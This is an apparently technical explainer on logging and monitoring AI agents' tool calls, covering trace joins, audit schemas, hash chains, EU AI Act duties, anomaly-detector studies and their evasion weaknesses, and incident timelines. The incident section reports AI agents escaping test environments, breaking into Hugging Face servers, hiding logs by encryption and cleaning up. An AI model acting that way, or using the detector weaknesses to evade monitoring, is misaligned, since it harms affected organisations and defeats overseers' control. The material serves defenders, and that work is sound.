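- The field is optional, so a client can leave it out, and a mail service bought from another company may discard it.
- Nobody signs it. A malicious client can copy another task's trace ID, so a shared ID is good evidence only when the programs that wrote it are honest.
- The final flag shows whether the caller kept a record of the trace. Engineers who monitor performance often keep only a sample to save money. If the company keeps one trace in a hundred, it will probably have none for the renewal, so audit records need a separate rule that keeps everything.
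- Thursday's session gets a new trace ID. To connect it with Monday's, the application also has to log an identifier for the conversation.

A related field, `baggage`, carries extra information to every system along the way. It would be convenient for the conversation's number, but putting the customer's name there would be a bad idea because outside servers may receive it too. ContextForge, an open-source gateway, copies only headers on an approved list into baggage, according to IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration*.

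### The five calls in three logs

Suppose the company records the renewal at all three points and sends web fetches through the gateway. Every entry names the manager and the assistant, but the listing omits those names, shortens the trace ID to `4bf9`, and adds a number for the call.

```text
APPLICATION
09:14:02  4bf9/01  search_mail    12 results added to context
09:14:05  4bf9/02  open_mail      message 8841, 1,900 characters added
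09:14:09  4bf9/03  open_file      contract 207, 20,000 characters added
09:14:14  4bf9/04  read_contacts  40 records added
09:14:20  4bf9/05  fetch_page     600 characters added

GATEWAY
09:14:02  4bf9/01  search_mail    allowed
09:14:05  4bf9/02  open_mail      allowed
09:14:09  4bf9/03  open_file      allowed
09:14:14  4bf9/04  read_contacts  allowed
09:14:20  4bf9/05  fetch_page     allowed, 1,150 characters sent outside,
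                                  600 returned

MAILBOX, FILE STORE AND DATABASE
09:14:02  4bf9/01  mailbox        37 messages matched, 12 returned
09:14:05  4bf9/02  mailbox        message 8841 returned
09:14:09  4bf9/03  file store     contract 207 returned, 31,000 characters
09:13:51  4bf9/04  database       40 records returned
```

Joining the entries on the trace ID and the call number gives one row per call:

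| Call | Matched | Returned | Entered the context | Sent outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search mailbox | 37 messages | 12 messages | 12 messages | Nothing |
| 2. Open email | – | 1 message | 1,900 characters | Nothing |
| 3. Open contract | – | 31,000 characters | 20,000 characters | Nothing |
| 4. Read contacts | 40 records | 40 records | 40 records | Nothing |
| 5. Fetch address | – | 600 characters | 600 characters | 1,150 characters |

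No single log contains all of this. The match count comes from the mailbox, the context entries from the application, and the amount sent from the gateway. In call 3, the application cut the contract to its first 20,000 characters, so nothing in the last 11,000 can have leaked through call 5. If the price list is an appendix, the company's lawyers may be able to rule out that it leaked.

The join also corrects an ordering error. The database's clock runs 23 seconds slow, so its entry has the earliest time, but the call number correctly places it fourth.

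Suppose the log had no trace ID or call numbers, and the manager had a second conversation open about a trade fair. In that conversation, the assistant read the same 40 contacts for the invitations and fetched the venue's public page, all within the same half minute. Both conversations used her authority and the same assistant, so even a delegated identity wouldn't distinguish them.

The database now has two identical entries, and nothing shows which belongs to the renewal. Sorted by time, both come before the outside email, so it looks as if the assistant read the contacts before it received any of the stranger's text.

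More seriously, the gateway's log has an email, a contract and a suspicious fetch that may or may not belong together. There are four ways to divide the three between two conversations:

- All three were in one conversation, and the email could have caused the contract to leak.
- The email and the fetch were together. The stranger's text could have caused the fetch, but the contract wasn't there to send.
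- The contract and the fetch were together. The assistant may have been careless, but the email didn't cause it.
- The fetch was on its own, and neither document was involved.

The application's log could settle this if it groups entries by conversation, but that log may be on the manager's laptop, or belong to a supplier who deletes it after 30 days. The full address in call 5 would also help, if the gateway stored it and the model hadn't reworded the contract. MCP's request numbers wouldn't help, because a client may reuse a number once it has an answer to the earlier request, and two clients can both have a request numbered 2 at once.

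### OpenTelemetry's names for agent activity

A shared identifier doesn't help much if one product writes the tool's name under `tool` and another under `function_called`. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a parent. A trace is the tree of spans that belong to one task.

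OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines one kind of span for a call to a model that produces a response or requests a tool call. The span's name combines the operation with the model. For an MCP call, `mcp.method.name` holds the method and `gen_ai.tool.name` the tool. The renewal would produce six spans for model calls and five for tool calls, with the work of the mailbox, the file store and the database recorded beneath them.

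MCP has moved towards this approach. Its maintainers deprecated the protocol's own Logging feature in July 2026 and recommend OpenTelemetry instead, or plain error output for servers on the user's own computer. The old feature will keep working for at least twelve months.

The field names aren't final. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that the conventions for generative AI and MCP were still in "Development" status, with no public date for a stable version. Wang (2026) wrote in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved in June to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August. Greptime considers it reasonable to build on them anyway because the main concepts have settled. Both sources come from companies that sell products in this area, but the advice seems sound, since renaming a field later is easier than recovering data that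 was never recorded.

OpenTelemetry's older list has four MCP attributes: the method, the protocol version, the resource's address and a session ID. The session ID is outdated because MCP has since removed its sessions. None of the four holds a sensitivity label or a policy decision. The conventions grew out of performance monitoring, so a company that wants an audit trail should expect to add those fields itself.

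### Microsoft Purview's Copilot records

Purview is Microsoft's set of tools for data governance and compliance, and it stores audit records for Microsoft 365 Copilot. A record typically covers one prompt and its response, not one tool call. If the renewal had run in Copilot, with call 5 as a web search, the main fields might look like this (with the identifiers shortened):

```json
{
  "CreationTime": "2026-09-14T09:14:31",
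  "Operation": "CopilotInteraction",
  "UserId": "sales-manager@example.com",
  "CopilotEventData": {
    "AppHost": "BizChat",
    "ThreadId": "conversation-71",
    "AccessedResources": [
      { "ID": "message-8841", "Action": "Read",
        "XPIADetected": false },
      { "Name": "contract-207.docx", "Action": "Read",
        "SensitivityLabelId": "confidential" }
    ],
    "AISystemPlugin": [ { "Id": "BingWebSearch" } ],
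    "Messages": [ { "ID": "1", "isPrompt": true },
                  { "ID": "2", "isPrompt": false } ]
  }
}
```

This covers much of the list of fields. It includes the user, the application, the conversation, the resources and their sensitivity labels. Microsoft also documents fields for the agent's name and version, whether each action succeeded, and any policy that blocked it. `XPIADetected` shows whether Microsoft's software detected an injected instruction in a resource. A value of `false` means only that the detector didn't flag the email.

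An investigator could learn from this one record that Copilot read an email and a confidential contract and searched the web while answering the same prompt, which would justify a closer look. But the documented fields don't include when Copilot accessed each resource or the text of the web search, so the record would be the same if Copilot had searched the web before opening anything. They also don't include the amount of data returned. The messages have a size field, but Microsoft says it is currently not used.

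The name `AccessedResources` also doesn't distinguish content returned to Copilot from content that influenced its response. Microsoft's description of the audit fields defines it as everything Copilot accessed in response to the request, while Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* defines it as the files Copilot used to respond. If Copilot opened ten files and drew on two, these lists would differ. In a sample record from the overview, someone uses Copilot in Word with a document open. The document appears under `Contexts`, the field for where the user was, and `AccessedResources` is empty. An administrator who searched only `AccessedResources` would conclude that Copilot had read nothing.

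The overview's formal schema doesn't include the newer fields for injection, policy and status, so a developer who built a log reader from it alone would miss them. The records themselves also had a gap for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. Microsoft had fixed it by the time Office 365 for IT Pros published *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025).

The records identify messages but don't contain their text. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants, Microsoft says that the audit log holds only the transcript's thread ID and that a separate product tries to retrieve the chat. Microsoft also says that administrators must export the results and search them offline to filter by `AccessedResources`. The field names can also be misleading. In the API that returns the interactions themselves, Microsoft uses `sessionId` for the whole conversation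 thread and `requestId` for one prompt with its response.

Coverage is widening from chat to agents that act on their own. Microsoft says that Purview supports agent-to-tool and agent-to-agent interactions for agents managed through its Agent 365 service, and that administrators should audit these agents as they would users.

### Hash chains

All of these records are of limited value if someone can edit them afterwards. A hash chain makes editing detectable. Each entry includes a digest computed from its own contents and the digest of the entry before it:

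*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the text of entry *i*, *h*ᵢ is its digest, ‖ means joining two texts end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. Computing a digest is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same SHA-256 digest.

Suppose an administrator changes entry 3 of the application's log to hide that the contract was opened. The entry's contents no longer produce *h*₃, so a check fails there. If he replaces *h*₃ with the correct value, the check fails at entry 4, because *h*₄ was computed from the old *h*₃. Removing or reordering entries in the middle also makes the check fail.

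He could also recompute everything from entry 3 onwards, and the new chain would be consistent. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone else holds a copy of a later digest. If the application sends its latest digest to a separate system every minute, he can't change anything older than a minute without causing a mismatch. The other system stores only 32 bytes each time and never receives the confidential data.

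None of this shows that the log is complete. If the application never writes an entry for call 5, the chain runs from entry 1 to entry 4 and passes every check. It also passes if the application writes a false entry, because the digest is computed from whatever text the application writes. The administrator can also delete the newest entries if no digest of them has yet left the machine.

The company needs a second source to find a missing entry. The gateway's log has five entries for trace `4bf9`, so an application log with four entries for that trace is missing one. This comparison works only for calls that pass through both recording points.

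Hash chains also have to allow for deletion, since few companies keep logs forever. Before deleting the oldest entries, a company can save the digest of the last entry it will delete and use it as the starting value for the remaining chain.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles contain the main duties:

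- **Article 12:** the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.
- **Article 19:** the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
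- **Article 26:** the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, whose changes the law firm Osborne Clarke marks in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendments are now in force, according to another law firm in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The dates depend on the kind of system:

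| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| Existing parts of large EU databases listed in Annex X | 31 December 2030 |

The two later dates come from the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank. Cobalt, also a law firm, gives recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement and border control as examples for Annex III.

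Drafting a contract renewal isn't on that list, so these duties wouldn't cover the manager's assistant even after 2027. They probably would apply if the company used the same software to rank job applicants. The classification depends on the system's purpose, regardless of how many mailboxes and databases it can reach.

The Act also leaves most of the design to the company. Article 12 mostly states what the logs are for and lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. For those, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for a recruiter's agent, so the agent's developers must decide whether to record a tool call's destination or the amount sent.

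Six months is also a short time for an agent with memory. If a stranger's email puts a note in the assistant's memory in March and the assistant acts on it in December, a log kept only for the six-month minimum may no longer show where the note came from. Some products fall slightly short of that minimum by default. For AI applications from other companies, Purview keeps audit records for 180 days, one to four days less than six months. A recruiter who relied on those records alone would have to export them before they expired to meet the minimum.

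## How software finds an abnormal session

If 200 employees each start ten sessions a working day, their company collects about 10,000 session logs a week, far more than anyone can read. Software has to choose which sessions a person should look at, and much of it looks for anomalies. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline, a description of normal sessions. The baseline for the renewal assistant might be that its sessions each make four to eight tool calls, open one customer's files, and rarely fetch a web page after reading contact records.

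### Unusual, forbidden and hostile sessions

Call 5 in the contract renewal was an anomaly, a policy violation and part of an attack, but each of these can occur without the other two.

On the last evening of the quarter, the manager asks the assistant for thirty renewals in one session. Nothing in the baseline resembles this, but she is allowed to do it and nobody is attacking her. Staff in another office have had the assistant paste contract clauses into an outside translation site every week for a year. That breaks the rule that contract terms stay inside the company, but the baseline now counts it as normal. An attack can also look normal and break no rule. For example, an outsider pretending to be the customer's accountant might email a false billing address, which the assistant copies into the draft. The assistant makes the same calls as for any other renewal, and the company doesn't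 forbid using details from a customer's email.

An anomaly detector finds an attack only if the attack is unusual in some way that the detector measures. It also finds ordinary mistakes. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) defines a sequence of tool calls as abnormal if its order departs from earlier sessions or its content doesn't fit together. By that definition, a sequence is abnormal if a clinic's assistant sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist, whether an attacker or a faulty lookup table caused the error.

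Someone also has to decide whose sessions the baseline describes. The manager's own history is the most relevant, but she may prepare only a few renewals a month. The history of all 200 employees provides more data but mixes sales with payroll. If the assistant was already leaking data when the company recorded its baseline, the baseline includes the leak as normal behaviour.

Baselines also go out of date. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on ordinary software logs, attributes much of the drift in log data to software updates and configuration changes. Changing an agent's model can also make its baseline out of date, for example if the new model opens the contract before the email and the old one did the reverse. The review adds that the events most useful for a diagnosis are often rare.

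*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and concludes that even detailed logs don't necessarily provide sufficient evidence. It recommends that analysts match each claim to its evidence and to a reference criterion. An alert should therefore name the measure and baseline it used, so that an investigator can check why the session was flagged as abnormal.

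### Rules, amounts, order and content

Detectors differ mainly in which parts of the log they use.

A fixed rule needs no baseline, so it works from the first day. For example, the company could set an alert for any session that opens a confidential file and then sends more than 500 characters to an unapproved outside address. Call 5 sent 1,150 characters, so it would trigger the alert. The rule is easy to explain, but it would miss a leak of 400 characters. Liu and colleagues argue that writing comprehensive rules takes a lot of manual work and still leaves gaps.

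Software can also look for unusual amounts. If sessions read 30 contact records on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the 40 records in call 4 are less than one standard deviation above normal, while 4,000 would stand out. The amount of outgoing text is more revealing. If the assistant's web requests usually send about 80 characters, call 5 sent 14 times as much. Unfamiliar resources can also trigger alerts, such as a customer's folder that the assistant opens for the first time on the manager's behalf. This would help catch someone browsing other teams' files, but it would also produce an alert whenever the manager took on a new customer.

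Checking for an unusual order of calls is an older technique that security researchers first applied to the requests a program makes to its operating system. A conventional program tends to repeat the same short patterns, but agents are less regular. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports that STIDE, a detector of this kind, flagged 26 of 28 clean runs as abnormal. Two broader monitors, AIDE and Falco, raised false alarms only when an agent had legitimately changed its own stored state.

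Finally, software can inspect the content of a session. It might compare an outgoing address with the text of the contract, search for phrases typical of injected instructions, or use a second language model to check whether an action served the user's request. This is the most direct way to find a leak, but the software needs access to the confidential text.

### A score for the order of calls

A simple detector counts how often each tool call is followed by each possible next call in normal sessions. It uses these counts to estimate *p*, the probability of a call given the one before. It then converts each probability to bits with the formula −log₂ *p* and adds up the bits for the session. A call with a one-in-two chance adds 1 bit, a one-in-four call adds 2, and rarer calls add more.

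The renewal's five calls have four steps between them. With probabilities invented for illustration, the score works out as follows:

| Step | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Search mailbox, then open email | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Open email, then open contract | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| Open contract, then read contacts | 0.2 | 2.32 |
| Read contacts, then fetch web page | 0.002 | 8.97 |
| Whole session | 0.000072 | 13.8 |

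The last step supplies about 65% of the total, so the score also shows an investigator where to start.

A month later, another customer has moved offices. The manager asks the assistant to prepare the renewal and check the new address on the customer's website. The assistant searches the mailbox, opens the customer's email, opens the contract, reads the contacts and fetches the page. This session also scores 13.8 bits. The score uses only the names of the tools, so no threshold can separate this session from the leak. To tell them apart, the software needs other fields, such as the destination and the amount of data sent.

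An attack's score also depends on what everyone else does. If staff often checked customers' websites after reading their contacts, the last probability might be 0.3, and the same leak would score only 6.5 bits. A detector that scores each session separately could also miss an attack spread over several sessions.

Long sessions can also score high when every step is ordinary. Twenty steps, each with a probability of 0.5, add up to 20 bits, more than the leak. Dividing the total by the number of steps corrects for this, but then one bad step among forty harmless ones may barely change the average. The detector could score each session by its least probable step alone, but it would then flag every session with one rare step in it.

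The probabilities of rare steps are also difficult to estimate. If the probability of a fetch straight after the assistant reads contacts is 0.002, a baseline with 500 examples of it reading contacts would contain about one such fetch. A step that never occurs in the baseline has an estimated probability of zero and an infinite score. Developers avoid this by replacing the zero with a small number, but the number they choose determines how suspicious every new combination of tools will look.

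### Agents with a fixed workflow

Liu and colleagues' system, TraceAegis, learns more from normal sessions than how likely each step is. It identifies which tools come before others and which can appear in either order, then cuts each session into short units. A language model summarises when each unit occurs, for instance that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances.

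The researchers tested it on two of their own agents, one directing patients to clinics and the other handling purchase requests. For each, they produced 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal sessions had an unfamiliar, malicious sequence of calls. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis found 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic sessions and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchasing sessions. DeepSeek-V3 alone found 233 and 227. The published precision and accuracy are consistent with a test set of 300 normal sessions for each agent, with false alerts on about 10 clinic sessions (3%) and 21 purchasing sessions (7%). When TraceAegis used Gemma-3-27B, the weakest of the five models in the clinic test, it raised false alerts on about 36% of normal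 clinic sessions.

These are good results for agents whose behavior hardly varies. Real models made the tool calls, but the researchers built the tools and wrote the tasks. The clinic agent also follows a fixed workflow that starts with its symptom tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors and lists no test of TraceAegis under conditions that differed from its training data.

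The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that looked for software vulnerabilities at a technology company. TraceAegis found 132 (94.3%) of the 140 anomalies they had planted in the sequence of calls. This agent was closer to real use, though it too had a fixed workflow. The 94.3% covers only planted anomalies, so it doesn't measure false alerts.

TraceAegis could suit a company whose renewals always follow the same steps, but someone would have to check the training sessions carefully because the system never discards a relationship it has learned between tools. If the baseline includes an undetected leak, adding more normal sessions won't remove the relationships learned from it.

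### Does a detector need to read the content?

A company would prefer to monitor agents without storing another copy of the emails and contracts they handle. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compares detectors that used only metadata with detectors that also used the text. The metadata was the tool's name, a code computed from its inputs, and the length of the response. The detectors that used the text received it as numerical summaries of the meaning of each input and response.

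His main data came from RAS-Eval, a benchmark with 80 tasks and 34 tools. It provided 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which an attacker had changed a tool's inputs, its output or both. The sessions were recorded runs of real models, but the tasks came from the benchmark and the attacks were simulated.

He measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A detector using metadata alone reached 0.640, and the same type of detector reached 0.917 when it also used content. The best method, built from many small decision trees, reached 0.975 with content.

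This suggests that metadata alone isn't enough, at least for attacks that change the text passing through a tool but not the choice of tools. Even with content, a detector in one breakdown found 86.9% of attacks that changed both inputs and outputs, but only 36.8% of those that changed just an input, such as a file path. The decision trees also flagged 7.1% of harmless RAS-Eval sessions, and 27.4% on a second benchmark with shorter sessions and more subtle attacks.

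A further weakness of the RAS-Eval result is that the harmless sessions came from eight models, but the attacked sessions all came from one, glm-4-flash. A detector that reads text might partly be recognising that model's writing style. Zavrak acknowledges that he couldn't rule this out.

Abbasi and colleagues found clearer examples of such shortcuts in two other benchmarks. In AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic sessions, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and in under 5% of the attacked ones because of how its creators generated them. In recorded runs from AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of compromised sessions and in no harmless ones. A detector could score almost perfectly on either benchmark without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

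### The study behind the 66.7% figure

In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to detect malicious OpenTelemetry traces. The training data included 35,026 synthetic traces, but he measured the false-positive rate on 15 harmless traces. The model called 10 of them malicious, a rate of 66.7%. With so few traces, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 85%. Zavrak cites the 66.7% rate but describes the study misleadingly. His summary describes classification on 35,000 synthetic traces, and his comparison table lists the method as decision trees.

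The full results are worse than the headline figure. The model could answer "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", but it never answered "benign". Of the 15 malicious traces, it called 9 malicious and 6 suspicious. It called 5 of the harmless traces suspicious and the rest malicious, so harmless traces were slightly more likely than attacks to get the most serious label. In one harmless trace, an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report to someone, and the model called this data exfiltration.

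Del Rosario thinks the model learned to treat almost any series of steps as an attack because about 90% of its training data concerned attacks. He added two worked examples and instructions saying that most company workflows are harmless, but the scores didn't change. The same model correctly answered 74.3% of 70 multiple-choice security questions, so its knowledge of security did not carry over to reading traces.

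He calls the test traces real when presenting the results, but he writes in the limitations section that he evaluated the model on synthetic traces. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence of how often a well-trained detector would raise false alerts. It is more useful as a warning to train detectors on plenty of ordinary work.

### Unfamiliar tasks and tools

Detectors often look better in tests than in use because the test resembles the training data. Zavrak measured this by splitting the same sessions into training and test sets in two ways. A metadata detector scored 0.898 when he split them at random, so that both sets shared tasks, but only 0.640 when the test set contained only unseen tasks. Different tasks use different tools, and he concludes that the detector had learned which tools went with which tasks.

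Abbasi and colleagues extended this to tools. They trained several detectors on AgentDrift, then hid some of the tool names in the test sessions, as if the company had connected new systems. When they went from hiding no tools to hiding all of them, the AUROC of a detector that had learned the order of calls fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and the share of harmless sessions it flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler detector that ignored tool names kept an AUROC of 0.830 throughout, and it did better than the first detector well before every tool was hidden.

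When the researchers randomly hid a fifth of the tool names during training, the order-based detector learned to handle unknown tools and flagged only 5% to 7% of harmless sessions, no matter how many tool names they hid in the test. Its AUROC still dropped, to 0.794.

Every detector trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on another benchmark, AgentDojo, with an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520. Detectors trained on AgentDojo itself reached 0.741 to 0.996, so its sessions do contain patterns that a detector can learn. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and definition of a successful attack, and the experiment can't show which of these differences caused the poor results.

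One method that did transfer is Meta's AlignmentCheck, which gives a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and uses it to check whether the latest action pursues a goal the user didn't set. The model isn't given the tool results, so it never sees the attacker's text. The researchers got an AUROC of about 0.93 on AgentDojo with each of two models, but this may be optimistic because Meta had tested AlignmentCheck's instructions on AgentDojo. In the renewal, AlignmentCheck would have to determine whether fetching an outside page served the manager's request, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know than whether the fetch was rare.

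None of these tests included an attacker who adapts to the detector. The researchers did try one crude change. When they lengthened the attacker's text, the share of attacks one detector found fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, because it had learned to associate attacks with short tool results. Only one of the eleven evaluations they audited included attackers who adapt.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 sessions

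The tests described so far contained a far higher share of attacks than a company would expect in its own logs. Attacks made up 16% to 86% of the test data in the audited evaluations that mixed attacks with harmless sessions. Because attacks should be rare in a company's logs, an alert there is less likely to indicate a real attack than an alert in these tests.

Take 100,000 sessions, of which 10 are malicious. The detector finds 95% of malicious sessions and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

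- true alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than 1% of the alerts are true. If each takes ten minutes to check, the team spends 168 hours finding nine or ten attacks. A detector that found every attack would barely raise that percentage, because it would add only half a true alert on average.

For half the alerts to be true, the 99,990 harmless sessions can produce only 9.5 false alerts, so the false-positive rate must fall to about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example.

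In general, if π is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is:

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

Abbasi and colleagues use this formula and credit Axelsson with describing the effect for intrusion detection in 2000. The next table shows the formula's results for published detection and false-positive rates, again assuming 10 malicious sessions in 100,000.

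| Detector and test | Attacks detected | Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, clinic agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 9.6 | 3,300 |
| Zavrak's decision trees, RAS-Eval | 92.7% | 7.1% | 9.3 | 7,100 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 8.8 | 3,800 |
| The same, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 8.7 | 31,300 |

The rates come from different tests, so the rows don't show which detector is best, only how far these results are from 0.0095%. The experiments were also too small to demonstrate such a low rate. Even a detector that raised no false alerts would have to be tested on about 32,000 harmless sessions to show a rate that low with 95% confidence. Abbasi and colleagues used 825 in their main test, and one of their detectors flagged none of them, which shows only that its false-positive rate was probably below 0.4%.

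The share of alerts that are true also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to distinguish from attacks. One detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives. When attacks made up 2% of sessions, 11.7% of its alerts were true if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A company whose staff often fetch outside pages while working on contracts can expect a share closer to 3.9%.

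### Fewer and more useful alerts

A company can combine signals, for example by raising an alert only when a session has both an unusual order of calls and confidential text in an outgoing request. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are attacks, each detector finds 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless sessions, and their errors are independent. Both detectors will flag about 9 of the attacks and 10 harmless sessions, so nearly half the alerts are true.

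However, two detectors' errors are rarely independent. The manager's request to check a customer's new address could look strange to both. If the second detector also flagged a fifth of the first one's false alerts, 200 would remain. A second check helps most when it uses different information. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes LogRAG, a system in which a language model reassesses log entries that another component has flagged. The model could consider the user's request as well as the log, but if it dismisses a real attack, nobody will look at that session again.

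Del Rosario suggests using rules to select risky operations, such as outside network calls, before a model examines them. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 sessions read outside text, opened confidential data and then sent something out, and these included all 10 attacks, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 20 false alerts instead of 1,000. But the harmless sessions in this group are the ones that look most like attacks. If the false-positive rate rose in the same proportion as it did for AgentDrift's hard negatives, there would be about 65 false alerts. That would still be a large improvement, provided the rules didn't exclude any attacks.

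The software can also limit the workload by ranking sessions, so that the team reviews only the top 50 rather than every session above a threshold. The ranking can take account of potential harm, so that a confidential contract going to an unknown website comes before an odd series of calendar searches. But a good AUROC doesn't guarantee that attacks will rank near the top. At Zavrak's 0.975, an attack would on average have about 2,500 of the 99,990 harmless sessions ranked above it.

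The company could also give each agent a narrower task. An assistant that only prepares renewals might use four tools and a short list of approved websites. Fetching any other site would break a rule, so the software could block the call without estimating how unusual it was. The baseline would also be tighter because the agent would do the same few things each time, much like the agents on which TraceAegis performed well. But renewals that needed more research would go to a person or a general-purpose agent. That agent would then handle the unusual jobs, for which a baseline is least useful.

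## What logs revealed in real intrusions

In a real intrusion, unlike in a benchmark, defenders don't know in advance which sessions are attacks. Somebody has to notice the intrusion first, often from records that weren't designed for detecting one. Four incidents in 2025 and 2026 have enough public dates to show how long this took and which logs helped.

Detection happens when a signal appears, such as an alert or a warning from another company. Response happens when someone acts on the signal, for instance by revoking a token. Reconstruction is working out afterwards what happened. An organisation can be good at one and bad at another, and a log that didn't help detect an intrusion may still be essential for reconstructing it.

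In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's health insurance programme. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into the servers of the model host Hugging Face during testing. The same month, agents being tested at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and software projects on the internet. In all three cases, the organisation that ran the agent had a record of its session.

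The fourth case differs from the others because attackers abused an AI chatbot's connection to other systems, and the chatbot itself did not malfunction. In August 2025, they used stolen tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot to copy customer records from the systems of companies that had set up the connection.

| Incident | First recorded evidence | First alert | First action | Notice to those affected |
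|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, in its own account | 9 July 2026 | By 13 July | 13 July: cuts off the agents | 16 July: public notice |
| Events leading up to it, in OpenAI's account | 20 April 2026 | 27 June | 5 July: takes a compromised service offline | 20 July: tells Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | None known at the time; OpenAI found the activity by 12 August | Not public | 10 September |
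| AISI | 25 July 2026 | 28 July | 28 July, within an hour | Before AISI's public report, date not given |
| Salesloft Drift, at Cloudflare | 9 August 2025 | 23 August: warning from Salesforce and Salesloft | 20 August: Salesloft revokes the tokens | 2 September: Cloudflare tells its customers |

The second column gives the earliest event that investigators later found in a log, whether or not anyone noticed it at the time.

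### Hugging Face notices an intruder

Hugging Face runs software that processes the datasets its users upload. The agents used uploaded datasets to get into that software, then moved into the company's internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to an anomaly detector that uses a language model to sort through security telemetry, the routine records that servers, networks and accounts produce. The detector flagged the break-in by correlating several signals.

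Here, combining signals detected an intruder that nobody had planned for. Hugging Face hasn't published which signals the detector combined or how many false alerts it raises in an ordinary week, so the case shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

According to Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents entered production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July. OpenAI's records show a production server first returning its confidential settings at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. The last action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 on Monday, almost 58 hours later. Over that weekend the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

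Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That suggests a signal may have gone unread over the weekend, though the company didn't say so in its notice.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the intruding agents' own logs, which victims rarely get. The agents had taken over a code sandbox on another company's cloud service and used it as their base, and the logs came from there.

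According to the company's later summary, quoted at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators mapped the sandbox entries to the commands the agents had run. A language model helped them decipher most of the material that the agents had encrypted and split into pieces. They then matched the commands against Hugging Face's platform logs, which recorded what its servers had done in response. They identified about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups.

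A summary by noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives the daily counts:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up an outside base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
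| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

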